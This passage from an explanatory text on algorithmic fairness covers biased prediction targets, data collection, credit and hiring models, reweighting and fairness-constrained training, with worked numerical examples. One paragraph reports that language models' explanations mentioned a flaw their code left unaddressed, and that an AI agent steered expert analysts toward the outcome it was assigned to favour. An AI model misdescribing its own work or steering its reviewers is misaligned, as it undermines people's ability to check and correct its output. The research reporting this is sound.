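| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
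| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models identified many expensive patients and many sick ones, so a developer could have defended any of their targets. But the choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those ranked highest, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The commercial algorithm's 17.7% isn't directly comparable because its developers trained it on national data.

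The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers kept the same inputs and training process but replaced cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This reduction in excess illness at equal scores does not directly measure how many more Black patients would get help.

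A fairness constraint could easily have made things worse. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample (counting each patient once per year) but 17.7% of those above the cut-off, so the algorithm already selected them at a higher rate than white patients. A constraint requiring equal selection rates would have reduced their share. This strongly supports De-Arteaga and colleagues' advice to start with problem formulation when the recorded outcome is biased.

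The doctors' judgement did little to correct the bias that the target introduced. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked randomly among patients with similar scores.

### A new target compared with fairness constraints

*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) compares changing the label with adding a fairness constraint, which Obermeyer and colleagues did not do. It examines tax audits in the United States and focuses on income. In 2014 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited the lowest earners more often than any other group except people earning close to $1 million, even though misreporting becomes more common as income rises.

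They had about 71,900 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers from 2010 to 2014, so earlier decisions about whom to audit had not distorted the sample. Like the IRS, they first predicted whether a taxpayer had misreported, which they defined as understating the tax due by more than $200. They ranked everyone by this probability and simulated auditing the top 0.644%. They then tried several constraints across income groups. Finally, they removed the constraints and predicted the amount of misreported tax instead. All the models below are random forests, which average the results of many decision trees.

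| What the model predicted | Constraint | Revenue per year | Audits that found no significant misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of misreporting | None | $3.05 billion | 3.5% |
| Chance of misreporting | Equal audit rates (statistical parity) | $2.75 billion | 8.0% |
| Chance of misreporting | Equal true positive rates | $0.69 billion | 12.4% |
| Chance of misreporting | Equalized odds | $0.53 billion | 13.6% |
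| Chance of misreporting | Audit rates may not fall as income rises | $3.00 billion | 4.0% |
| Amount misreported | None | $10.22 billion | 23.3% |

The unconstrained model in the first row audited nobody in the top fifth of incomes. Predicting the amount owed moved audits towards high earners and brought in more than three times the revenue. A model that predicts probability ranks someone with a 90% chance of owing $500 above someone with a 30% chance of owing $50,000. Predicting the amount reverses that order, because the expected values are $450 and $15,000.

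The comparison slightly understates how well fairness constraints can work, however. Three of them applied to the model's predictions during training and no longer held once the researchers selected only the top 0.644% for audit. Even the model trained for equal audit rates produced unequal ones. The constraint applied to the final selection did hold and cost only $50 million, but it still left high earners with far fewer audits than their misreporting would justify.

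The new target also raised the cost of audits from $0.08 billion to $0.50 billion, and nearly a quarter of those audits fell on people who had not significantly misreported. When the researchers fixed the budget at $125 million and picked taxpayers by predicted amount, revenue dropped to $2.2 billion, less than the $3.7 billion from predicting the chance of misreporting.

An agency with a fixed budget might then choose a third target, the expected return per dollar spent on auditing. Using this target brought in far more money, but almost all the audits fell on people with low incomes. Auditing the top tenth of earners can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits, which the IRS conducts by mail. Mail audits are cheap partly because IRS policy treats an unanswered letter as an admission.

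### Outcomes that depend on earlier decisions

Sometimes the recorded outcome is the right thing to predict, but the care people received has already changed it. Suppose two groups of patients are equally ill. With ordinary care, 40% of them end up in hospital, and with extra care, 10% do. In the past, 60% of group A received extra care, but only 20% of group B did. The recorded hospital rates will be 22% for A and 34% for B. A model trained on everyone may rate group A as needing less help, even though its rate is lower only because more of its patients received extra care.

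The hospital wants to know what would happen to a patient without extra care. Write T = 0 for patients who didn't receive it, Y for the recorded outcome and Y(0) for the outcome a patient would have without it. Then

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0],

so the hospital can train the model only on patients who received ordinary care, and will get 40% for both groups. This works if patients with the same inputs X were otherwise alike whether or not they got extra care, and if every kind of patient sometimes went without it.

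Analysts now often leave such choices to AI. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, health care and employment. Without guidance, the six older models never handled this problem correctly in child welfare or health care. The five newer ones did so in 23% of child-welfare responses, 2% of health-care responses and 78% of employment responses. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not address it.

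When the prompt specified the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, 99–100% of the code was right. For the newer models, describing the intervention and how the agency would use the predictions was nearly always enough. So a manager can get a usable formulation by explaining the decision, but probably not by asking only for "a risk model". Reviewers may not catch a wrong formulation. Zhang and Coston cite a study by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that the researchers had randomly assigned their AI agent to favour.

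### When the objective is the problem

In the cases so far, a better target made the predictions describe people more accurately. But sometimes the prediction may already be accurate, and people object to the firm's goal.

De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that Staples' higher online prices for poorer customers would remain a problem even if the firm had estimated everyone's willingness to pay correctly. A more accurate model might be better at identifying the customers with the fewest alternatives. Similarly, even if Amazon counted its Prime members correctly, its decision added to an existing disadvantage, because people in the predominantly black neighbourhoods it left out were already more likely to lack shops selling fresh food.

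De-Arteaga and colleagues follow the legal scholar Deborah Hellman in separating these cases from ones like the health algorithm, where the output describes people inaccurately. Better measurement can fix that kind of error, but here the firm has to change its goal. Staples could have charged one price online, and Amazon could have aimed to cover each city without gaps. Amazon's target may also have been partly circular, since people have less reason to join Prime where it offers them less. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that enforcing statistical parity can also help in such cases, so a firm need not always replace its objective entirely.

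Passi and Barocas describe the same issue in university scholarships, where colleges predict how large a discount will persuade each applicant to enrol. A college can give one poor student $20,000, or split the money among four richer students who will pay the rest of their fees. By one estimate, the second choice earns the college an extra $240,000 over four years. Even if the model is right about every applicant, using it this way directs aid to students who need it less.

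Not everyone will agree that these objectives are unfair. Shops have long charged less where they face competition, and Staples' customers near a rival store benefited. Jacobs and Wallach recommend treating such disagreements openly as disputes about values, because people affected by a system can't easily take part in a mathematical argument.

### When no target is good enough

A firm may know that its recorded outcome is wrong but have no better one to use. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find fraudulent benefit claims, but fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish. According to Coston, the department used any inaccuracy in a claim as a proxy for fraud, which included honest mistakes. Investigators later found that the algorithm's errors varied with age and disability. To do better, the department would have had to collect data on a new outcome, perhaps by investigating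 intent in a sample of claims.

A replacement target can also be biased. Counting chronic conditions is better than counting costs, but a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count may still understate their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues also had laboratory results, but these help only with patients who took the tests. Need is also a proxy, because the programme aims to help the patients who will benefit most, and they may not be the sickest.

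If no available target is valid, the firm can decide not to build the model, which may be the only option for software that infers personality from faces. Even when the target is valid, there may be other reasons not to build the model. Zhang and Coston note that people may reasonably object to surveillance in child welfare, however well the model predicts.

In their survey of research on the analytics pipeline, Black and colleagues found little published work on how organisations decide whether to build a model. They suggest asking early whether a model would improve on the current process and whether the organisation has the data, skills and budget for it. Time pressure and clients' demands can lead teams to skip these questions. CarCorp stopped its project only after months of effort, because its models didn't work.

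Declining to build a model leaves the existing process in place, and that process may be worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite field experiments with 1,801 Airbnb hosts, who decided for themselves which guests to accept. The hosts were 19.2 percentage points less likely to accept requests from guests with names that sounded African American than from guests with names that sounded white.

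## Changing which data are collected

Collecting more data is a popular remedy for bias, and several of the student teams that Black and colleagues observed proposed it. But "more data" can mean several things. The lender could gather records of more borrowers from group B. It could learn more about each borrower, for instance by asking for rent receipts. Or it could record each loan's outcome more accurately, perhaps by checking whether a recorded default was really a billing error.

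Collecting data on more borrowers helps with sampling bias. Adding rent receipts helps when the existing inputs reveal little about people in group B, which is one form of differential subgroup validity. Checking the recorded defaults helps when those records are biased.

A lender can spend a lot on collecting the wrong data without correcting the bias. Suppose its records wrongly list 10% of B's repayers as defaulters. B's recorded repayment rate will then be about 45% instead of 50%, whether the lender has 400 records or 40,000. With 400 records, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so the lender has some reason to doubt the figure. With 40,000, it is 0.25 points, so the lender will be very confident in a rate that is about 5 points too low.

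### Why a representative sample may not be enough

A random sample of the population can still produce a biased model, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out. The training objective favours the majority, and a small group also supplies few records. If B makes up 5% of customers, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 50 people from B. If half of each group repays, the standard error of the lender's estimated repayment rate is 1.6 percentage points for A and 7 for B. More detailed patterns, such as how people in B with short credit histories repay, are even harder to estimate.

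To learn as much about B as about A, the lender would have to deliberately over-represent B in its sample. *Representation Matters* (2021) therefore treats each group's share of the training data as a design choice, like the choice of which error to minimise.

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, audited commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Two standard collections of test faces contained mostly lighter-skinned people, about 80% in one and 86% in the other, so a vendor could do well on them while failing people with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. On these photographs, IBM's software misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, Face++'s 34.5% and Microsoft's 20.8%. All three misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned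 men.

Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018. The error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 17.0% for IBM, 4.1% for Face++ and 1.5% for Microsoft. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. Better training data probably explain some of the improvement, but the audits can't show how much. Microsoft said it had both expanded its training data and improved its classifier, and every vendor knew by then how the test worked.

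### Where to spend a collection budget

Sampling equal numbers from each group is an alternative to a representative sample, but it can waste money. *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets* (Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an invented example. A researcher wants to detect deforestation in four countries and has a budget of 1,000 to label satellite images. An image costs 2 in country 3 and 1 in the other countries.

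Performance in each country is the square root of the effective number of images. An image from the country itself counts as 1, except in country 2, where it counts as 0.5. An image from another country counts as 0.3, because forests differ between countries.

| How the researcher spends the budget | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of images | 19.5 | 16.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
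| In proportion to each country's area | 19.7 | 16.7 | 19.7 | 17.6 | 18.4 |
| Always in the country with the worst performance | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| To get the highest average | 25.5 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 25.5 | 21.4 |

Helping the worst-off country first equalises performance, but it puts nearly half the budget (about 467) into country 2, where local images are least useful. To get the highest average performance, the researcher buys 500 images in country 1, 500 in country 4 and none elsewhere. Compared with buying equal numbers in each country, this avoids the expensive images in country 3 and so raises the total from 800 to 1,000. Country 2 is better off as a result, even though none of its own images are bought, but country 3's performance falls from 19.5 to 17.3.

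So the best way to spend the money depends on whose performance matters most, which the firm has to decide. It can give some groups more weight in the average. It could also penalise inequality, but a large enough penalty would make it prefer performances of 1, 1 and 1 for three groups to 2, 3 and 4, which are better for every group. Maximising the sum of the logarithms of the performances avoids this problem, because it gives more weight to gains for the worst-off group but never counts an improvement for every group as a loss.

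The firm doesn't know in advance how quickly each group's performance will improve, so it has to find out while collecting data. The lender might buy 100 records from each group, fit the model and measure each group's error rate, then buy another 100 from each and do the same again. If the error rate falls by three percentage points in B and half a point in A, and the records cost the same, the next batch should come from B. The lender repeats this until the money runs out or the gains become too small. In simulations of genetic risk scores for people of European and African descent, a similar adaptive method did better than equal or proportional sampling.

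Other methods, called active learning, choose individual records instead of groups. The algorithm selects the cases whose outcomes would be most informative, someone obtains those outcomes, and the model is fitted again. Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues cite work by Branchaud-Charron and colleagues in which one such method gave better predictions for minority groups than random sampling, without using group membership. Anahideh and colleagues, and separately Sharaf and Daumé, developed methods that select records to improve both accuracy and a chosen measure of fairness.

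None of these methods can remove noise, the error that only new input variables can reduce. If noise is the reason for B's high error rate, a rule that always samples from the worst-off group will keep collecting records from B without lowering that rate.

### Learning more about each person

About one in seven American households want a small loan and can't get one, often because they have little or no formal credit history. Most of these households have regular incomes and usually pay their bills on time. A lender could ask for their phone or electricity bills, but checking these takes time and money. In *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition*, Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2019) work out whose bills the lender should check.

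In their example, a lender has $2,000 and 13 applicants. A loan costs $400 and a check costs $50. Five applicants have full credit histories, and lending to each is worth $750 on average. The other eight have no history, and lending to each is worth $500 on average, because half of those loans would be worth $1,000 and half nothing. Without checks, the lender makes five loans, all to people with histories, for a total value of 5 × $750 = $3,750. If it checks the eight instead, it spends $400 and can afford only four loans. But it can expect to find four applicants whose loans are worth $1,000 each, for a total of 4 × $1,000 = $4,000.

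The checks are worthwhile because they can change decisions. Checking the five applicants with full histories would reveal nothing new, and checking anyone the lender would refuse regardless of their bills would also waste money. But the lender makes one fewer loan, and the five people with good histories now get no loans. "Value" here means value to society, as a government agency might judge it, so a profit-seeking lender might choose differently.

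The method assumes the lender already knows roughly what the checks will reveal. The lender could learn this by first checking a small random sample. The method improves decisions about the people checked but doesn't refit the model. If the lender keeps the bills and later sees who repays, it can add bill payments to the model's inputs.

Employers face similar choices in hiring, since a day of interviews costs much more than reading a CV. In *Making the Cut*, Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2019) designed algorithms that decide which applicants should go on to each more expensive stage. In simulations with data from a large American graduate programme in computer science, the algorithms either chose better applicants than the existing process or spent less.

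### How much thin credit files matter

The strongest evidence that missing information can cause a gap comes from American mortgages. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) matched the anonymised credit reports of 50 million people to property, lender and marketing records. They tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default after people applied for a mortgage.

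Their main measure was the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who repays above a randomly chosen person who defaults, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.863 for white applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. It was 0.787 for the poorest quarter of applicants and 0.868 for everyone else. The researchers had to infer minority status from names and addresses.

The model was one possible explanation, because a single formula might fit the majority better and American law bars credit-scoring models from using race. To test this, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, using 219 facts from each person's credit report. The table shows their results for XGBoost, an algorithm that combines many decision trees.

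| Model | White applicants | Minority applicants | Gap by minority status | Gap by income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing credit score | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 | 0.086 |
| New model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 | 0.077 |
| Separate model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 | 0.074 |
| New model, groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

A better algorithm ranked minority applicants more accurately than the old score had ranked white applicants. But it improved accuracy for everyone, so the accuracy gap between the groups barely narrowed. Using separate models or new weights hardly changed the gap further.

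Differences in the credit reports themselves explained much more of the gap in accuracy. The score was less accurate for people with few accounts, a short history or past defaults, and minority and low-income applicants were more likely to have such files. The measure of accuracy was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants' files into nine types and estimated that differences in the mix of types accounted for 46% of the gap by minority status and 53% of the gap by income.

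The rest of the gap was mostly among people with no past defaults. Minority and low-income households may have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict, but the evidence for this is only suggestive. The researchers also tried adding data on payday loans, which ordinary credit reports often leave out, but this didn't narrow the gap. A lender that bought the same data hoping to treat minority applicants more fairly might have wasted its money.

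To estimate the value of better information, Blattner and Nelson modelled lenders' decisions and made credit scores equally precise across groups. The approval rate for minority applicants rose from 37.4% to 45.4%, compared with 54.5% for white applicants, which closed about half the gap. For low-income applicants, it rose only from 35.7% to 36.5%. More precise scores also identify people whom lenders should have refused, and among low-income applicants these refusals nearly offset the new approvals.

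These figures are estimates that assume the scores become equally precise, since nobody knows which new records would make them so. Still, the study supports the doubt about treating differential subgroup validity mainly by changing the algorithm, which did little to narrow the gap in this market.

### People whose outcomes nobody sees

Thin credit files can also stay thin. Someone who can't get a loan can't build up a record of repaying one, so the next lender has just as little information about them.

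The lender's own data have a similar gap. The lender learns whether the applicants it approves repay, but not whether those it refuses would have. Suppose it approves only applicants with at least an 86% predicted chance of repaying, and its model gives those with no credit history a 70% chance. It refuses them all, so even if 90% of them would repay, it never collects the data that would correct the model. Some firms make the problem worse by guessing the missing outcomes. According to *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024), one common way to train hiring software is to treat everyone who never got an interview as someone the firm would not have hired, which turns old rejections into evidence against similar applicants.

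A lender can sometimes find a substitute for the missing outcomes. Blattner and Nelson checked whether rejected mortgage applicants fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. This is a rough guide to whether they would have fallen behind on a mortgage. Among approved applicants, only 42% of those who fell that far behind on other debts also did so on their mortgage, and 65% of those who fell behind on their mortgage had not fallen that far behind on other debts.

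Changes in how strict lenders are can also provide data on how people at the edge of approval repay. American regulators periodically examine whether banks lend enough in poorer areas, and banks approve more loans there shortly before an examination. Blattner and Nelson estimated that, among minority borrowers who were refinancing, 6.9% of those at the edge of approval defaulted, compared with an average of 5.5%. But this method can't reveal much about people whom banks would refuse even when they are less strict.

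The most direct solution is to approve some of the people the model would refuse. The earlier lender lost six times as much on a bad loan as it earned on a good one. If it approves 100 people with no credit history and the model is right that 70% will repay, it earns 70 units and loses 180, for a net loss of 110. If 90% repay, it earns 90, loses 60 and discovers a group of profitable customers. It can limit its losses by making the loans small. It could also test only people just below the threshold. At an 84% chance of repayment, 100 loans would produce a net loss of 12 units, but the lender would learn less about people further below the threshold.

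The lender should choose the test group at random from the people it wants to learn about. If loan officers pick people who seem trustworthy, the results will apply only to people whom loan officers would pick. The borrowers take a risk too, since anyone who defaults on an experimental loan ends up with a worse credit record.

### An experiment with hiring data

Employers risk less than lenders when they take a chance on an applicant to collect data, because a mistaken guess leads to a wasted interview instead of a bad loan. Li and colleagues studied 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants from their applications alone, and about 90% of interviews did not lead to a hire.

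The researchers trained an ordinary model on applications from 2016 and 2017 to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. They then built a second model that adds a bonus for unfamiliarity:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × B,

where B = √[(x − x̄)ᵀV⁻¹(x − x̄)]. Here x is a list of the applicant's characteristics, x̄ is the average applicant, and V describes how much the characteristics vary across the training records. V grows as records accumulate, so the bonus shrinks. Suppose two applicants each have a predicted chance of 20%. If the bonus is 3 points for someone with a common background and 10 points for someone with a rare one, their scores are 23% and 30%, and the second gets the interview. The researchers updated both models after every 100 applicants.

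They applied the models to nearly 40,000 applications from 2018 and 2019, choosing as many people as the recruiters had. About 13% of these applicants were Black or Hispanic.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Model with the bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Both models chose applicants the firm was much more likely to hire, but only the one with the bonus also chose more who were Black or Hispanic. A third approach, the ordinary model with a quota matching the applicant pool, had a hiring rate of only about 10%. But that quota was unusually rigid, because it applied to each batch of 100 applicants and left room for about one Black or Hispanic interviewee per batch, whether or not the batch contained a strong one.

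The bonus rewards any unusual combination of characteristics and isn't a fairness rule. On average, it was only slightly larger for Black and Hispanic applicants. Asian applicants were the majority of the pool, and their share of interviews fell from 57% under the recruiters to 43% under the model with the bonus. When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from the model, the Asian share rose to 63% and the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%. In a firm with different applicants, exploration might favour a different group.

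The hiring rates are also estimates, because the firm never interviewed most of the people the models chose. The researchers inferred these people's chances of being hired from similar applicants who did get interviews. This would be misleading if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the data didn't record. But the firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the people strict recruiters chose to interview were no more likely to be hired than those lenient recruiters chose. This suggests that recruiters weren't spotting such weaknesses.

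A more serious limitation is that the study shows little learning. The models could add an applicant's results to their data only if recruiters had also interviewed that person, and neither model clearly improved over 16 months. The evidence that exploration fills gaps in the data comes mainly from a simulation in which Black applicants became steadily stronger. The model with the bonus responded to this change much sooner than the ordinary model did. When the researchers simulated a decline instead, the model with the bonus sharply reduced the number of minority applicants it chose.

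Exploration also can't correct bias in the recorded outcome. The models predict whom this firm would hire, so if its interviewers underrate Black candidates, interviewing more Black candidates will produce more records with the same bias. Only 296 people in the training data had performance ratings, too few to train a model to predict performance instead, and those ratings could also be biased.

### Getting better outcomes

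A firm that distrusts its recorded outcomes can pay for better ones, as the IRS does with its random audits. An employer could have several managers rate the same work without knowing who did it. De-Arteaga and colleagues also recommend finding out why records are incomplete. A hospital whose files have more missing values for Black patients, for example, should look for the cause and change how staff record information.

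Extra opinions help only if people make different mistakes. Averaging ten ratings reduces the effect of one manager's bad day, but not of a prejudice that all ten managers share. Labels from online workers have the same problem, because they often reflect society's biases. Gao and Saar-Tsechansky, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, adapt active learning to this problem by accounting for how biased and how expensive each person's labels are.

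### Time, consent and synthetic records

Collecting new data is often slow. A lender that makes experimental loans today may have to wait two years to see who defaults, and by then its applicants or the economy may have changed.

Targeted collection also puts most of the burden on the people whom the existing system already serves badly. Applicants with thin credit files have to hand over phone bills that applicants with full files can keep private. De-Arteaga and colleagues call for informed consent, but this is harder to obtain when the person needs a loan. The lender can at least ask only applicants for whom the bills might change the decision, and it should tell them whether it will use the bills for that decision alone or keep them to train future models.

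Synthetic (computer-generated) records seem to avoid these costs. One way to make them is by simulation. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) simulates loan applicants from two groups. Applicants in one group have wealth of 50–89 and a 90% chance of having a job, while those in the other have wealth of 30–59 and a 70% chance. Even with equal numbers from each group and no explicit bias in the approvals, a model trained on these records identified a smaller share of the qualified applicants in the poorer group. Such data are useful for testing corrections, because the researchers know exactly what bias they put in. But the gap follows from numbers the researchers chose, so a lender can't use it to predict how its own customers will repay.

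The other way is to fit a generator to real records and use it to produce more like them. Suppose the lender has 100 borrowers from B, 50 of whom repaid, and generates 900 more. An analyst who treats all 1,000 as real will calculate a standard error of 1.6 points for B's repayment rate. The true figure is still 5 points, because the lender has observed only 100 people.

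## Changing how the model is trained

Generated records add no new information about group B, but the lender can still use its existing records differently. Ordinary training picks the model f with the lowest average loss, E[ℓ(Y, f(X))], where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Every record counts equally, and the formula has no term for groups. The lender can weight the records differently, add a condition the model must meet, or minimise something other than the average.

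To compare these changes, suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants with either high or low incomes, and income is the model's only input. In both groups, 80% of people with high incomes repay and 40% of people with low incomes do, but a larger share of group A has high incomes.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 400 (320 repay) | 100 (80 repay) |
| Low income | 200 (80 repay) | 300 (120 repay) |
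| Total | 600 (400 repay) | 400 (200 repay) |

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, ordinary training gives a model that approves everyone with a high income and refuses everyone else. It approves 66.7% of A and 25% of B, so B's approval rate is 0.375 times A's, and it makes the wrong decision for 30% of applicants.

### Giving records different weights

Reweighting makes group membership and the outcome unrelated in the training data. In Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, each record gets the weight

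P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome).

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually have it.

| | Records | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 400 | 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.9 | 360 |
| A, defaulted | 200 | 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 1.2 | 240 |
| B, repaid | 200 | 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.2 | 240 |
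| B, defaulted | 200 | 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.8 | 160 |

Both groups now have a weighted repayment rate of 60% (360 of 600 and 240 of 400). The lender needs only each borrower's group and outcome, and an algorithm that accepts weights. If the algorithm doesn't, the lender can duplicate some records and drop others to get the same proportions.

But equal repayment rates in the training data don't guarantee equal approval rates. In the example, the weights change the repayment rate from 80% to 77% for high incomes and from 40% to 43% for low ones. The model still approves applicants with high incomes and refuses those with low ones, so no decision changes. Income still predicts repayment, and incomes are still higher in A. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) tested reweighting on four datasets in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* and found that it often left a substantial gap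 between groups.

Reweighting also assumes that the groups' recorded repayment rates should not differ. Kamiran and Calders had in mind cases such as an employment bureau whose records show firms favouring white men for board positions. If B's members did default more often, the weighted data would misstate the risk of lending to them.

A more drastic method changes the outcomes themselves. The lender would mark 40 of B's defaulters as repayers and 40 of A's repayers as defaulters, choosing the people closest to the borderline. This also brings both groups to 60%. Kamiran and Calders found that this method reduced discrimination with little loss of accuracy. But the lender would be training the model on outcomes it knows to be false, and Agarwal and colleagues found that other methods often achieved a smaller gap for the same accuracy.

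Recent methods choose more carefully which records to change. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the model's loss in each group would change if a given record were removed. One version gives less weight to records that make predictions worse for the disadvantaged group and better for the other. In tests on seven datasets with four measures of fairness, this version cut the gap between the groups by more than half in 17 of the 28 combinations. A version that sets a separate weight for each record did so in 19.

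Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, edit the group column rather than weights or outcomes. They record some people in the favoured group with good outcomes as members of the other group. If the lender moved 100 of A's repayers to B, each group would have 300 repayers and 200 defaulters. A second version searches for the number of changes that works best, because other inputs can stand in for group membership. Across ten tasks and six types of model, the method raised the true positive rate of disadvantaged groups by 17.5% on average. It reduced the gap in favourable decisions by 47% and the gap in true positive rates by 51%.

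These are large improvements, but the method can only affect a model that uses group membership as an input.

The lender could also transform the inputs until they contain no information about group membership. Any model trained on them would satisfy statistical parity. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (Sohn, Lin and Song, 2026) argues that this sacrifices too much accuracy. A prediction is a function of the inputs, so it can't be more strongly related to group membership than all the inputs together, and it is often less so. Its method therefore alters the data only until the prediction is sufficiently unrelated to the group. This is useful for a firm that shares data with others and can't control which models they train, although the proof that fairness carries over to those models depends on some conditions.

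### Training under a constraint

Reweighting hopes for a fairer model, whereas a fairness constraint requires one. To limit the gap in approval rates to ε, the lender would minimise

average loss, subject to |P(approve | A) − P(approve | B)| ≤ ε.

The Lagrangian form moves the limit into the objective:

average loss + λ × (|P(approve | A) − P(approve | B)| − ε).

Here λ is the penalty, zero or higher, for each unit of excess gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that such a penalty is often easier to optimise with standard methods, while a strict constraint guarantees that the model meets the limit. If the lender simply picks a value of λ, the model may miss the limit and the lender may have to try another value.

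The four-fifths rule needs a different formula because it concerns a ratio. If B has the lower approval rate, the rule is

P(approve | B) / P(approve | A) ≥ 0.8.

De-Arteaga and colleagues use this rule as their example of a constraint, but their printed formula requires the difference between the rates to be at most 0.8, which is a much weaker condition. A lender that approved 90% of A and 11% of B would meet it, even though the ratio of the two rates is only 0.12. Anyone who wants to train a model to satisfy the four-fifths rule can rewrite the rule as P(approve | B) − 0.8 × P(approve | A) ≥ 0, which most methods for constrained training can handle.

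The reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues turns such a problem into a series of ordinary training runs. It treats training as a game in which one player chooses the model and the other sets λ, the penalty weight on the constraint. In the income example, each wrong decision adds 1 to the loss. With the four-fifths rule as the constraint, approving anyone in A also adds 0.8λ/0.6, and approving anyone in B subtracts λ/0.4, where 0.6 and 0.4 are A's and B's shares of the applicants.

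When the penalty is zero, approving all 500 people with low incomes produces 300 errors, because 300 would default, while refusing them produces 200, because 200 would repay. The model with the fewest errors therefore refuses them, and the ratio of approval rates is 0.375. This breaks the rule, so the penalty goes up.

At λ = 0.3, each approval adds 0.4 to the training objective in A and subtracts 0.75 in B. Approving everyone with a low income now gives 300 + 200 × 0.4 − 300 × 0.75 = 155, which is less than 200. The model that minimizes the objective therefore approves every applicant, the ratio rises to 1, and λ can be lowered again.

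The method keeps the models from all these rounds and, for each applicant, picks one of them at random. Here the best mixture has a 59% chance of picking the model that approves everyone and a 41% chance of picking the model that approves only applicants with high incomes. It approves 86% of A and 69% of B, a ratio of exactly 0.8, and the error rate rises from 30% to 36%.

Everyone with a high income gets a loan, but applicants with a low income are approved at random. Two identical applicants can get different answers, which a loan officer would find hard to explain. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that tries a range of penalties for breaking the rule and keeps one model. With only one yes-or-no input, that version would have to approve everybody to meet the rule. A real lender has many inputs, so it could usually meet the rule without approving everybody.

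The method works with any algorithm that can penalize errors differently for different records. It uses group membership during training but doesn't need it when someone applies. It can enforce statistical parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds. It can't enforce predictive parity, because that is checked only among the people the model approves, and that group changes with the model.

The guarantee is weaker for small groups. With most common types of model, the amount by which the model may exceed the limit on new applicants shrinks with the square root of the number of records in the group, so it can be about ten times as large for a group with 100 records as for one with 10,000.

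Ready-made software makes such methods easy to run. Of the 15 most cited papers on correcting bias that Hort and colleagues collected, ten have public implementations in fairness toolkits. But a manager still has to know what a setting means. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on these methods, warns that in the toolkit AIF360 the gap between two groups can be twice the limit the user enters when the software compares each group with the overall average. If the limit is 5 points and the average approval rate is 50%, two groups of equal size can have rates of 45% and 55%.

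### Constraints and wrong records

A model can also satisfy a fairness constraint and still fail the people the constraint is meant to help. Suppose one branch of the lender records late payments so strictly that 40 of B's 200 repayers appear as defaulters. To meet the lender's equal opportunity requirement, the model approves 80% of recorded repayers in each group. In B, that is 128 of the 160 repayers recorded correctly, and the requirement does not cover the other 40.

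If the model has learned to reject that branch's customers, it may approve only 4 of the other 40. It would then approve 132 of B's 200 true repayers, or 66%, while the lender's report would show no gap.

The damage depends on which records are wrong. If the 40 mistakes had been spread randomly among B's repayers, the model would have approved about 80% of the people affected, and equal opportunity would also have held for the true repayers. Theorems about recovering from biased data rely on similar assumptions about where the errors occur.

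Statistical parity avoids part of the problem because it doesn't use the recorded outcome. But the lender can still pick the wrong people within B, since the scores used to rank them come from the same records.

### Training against an adversary

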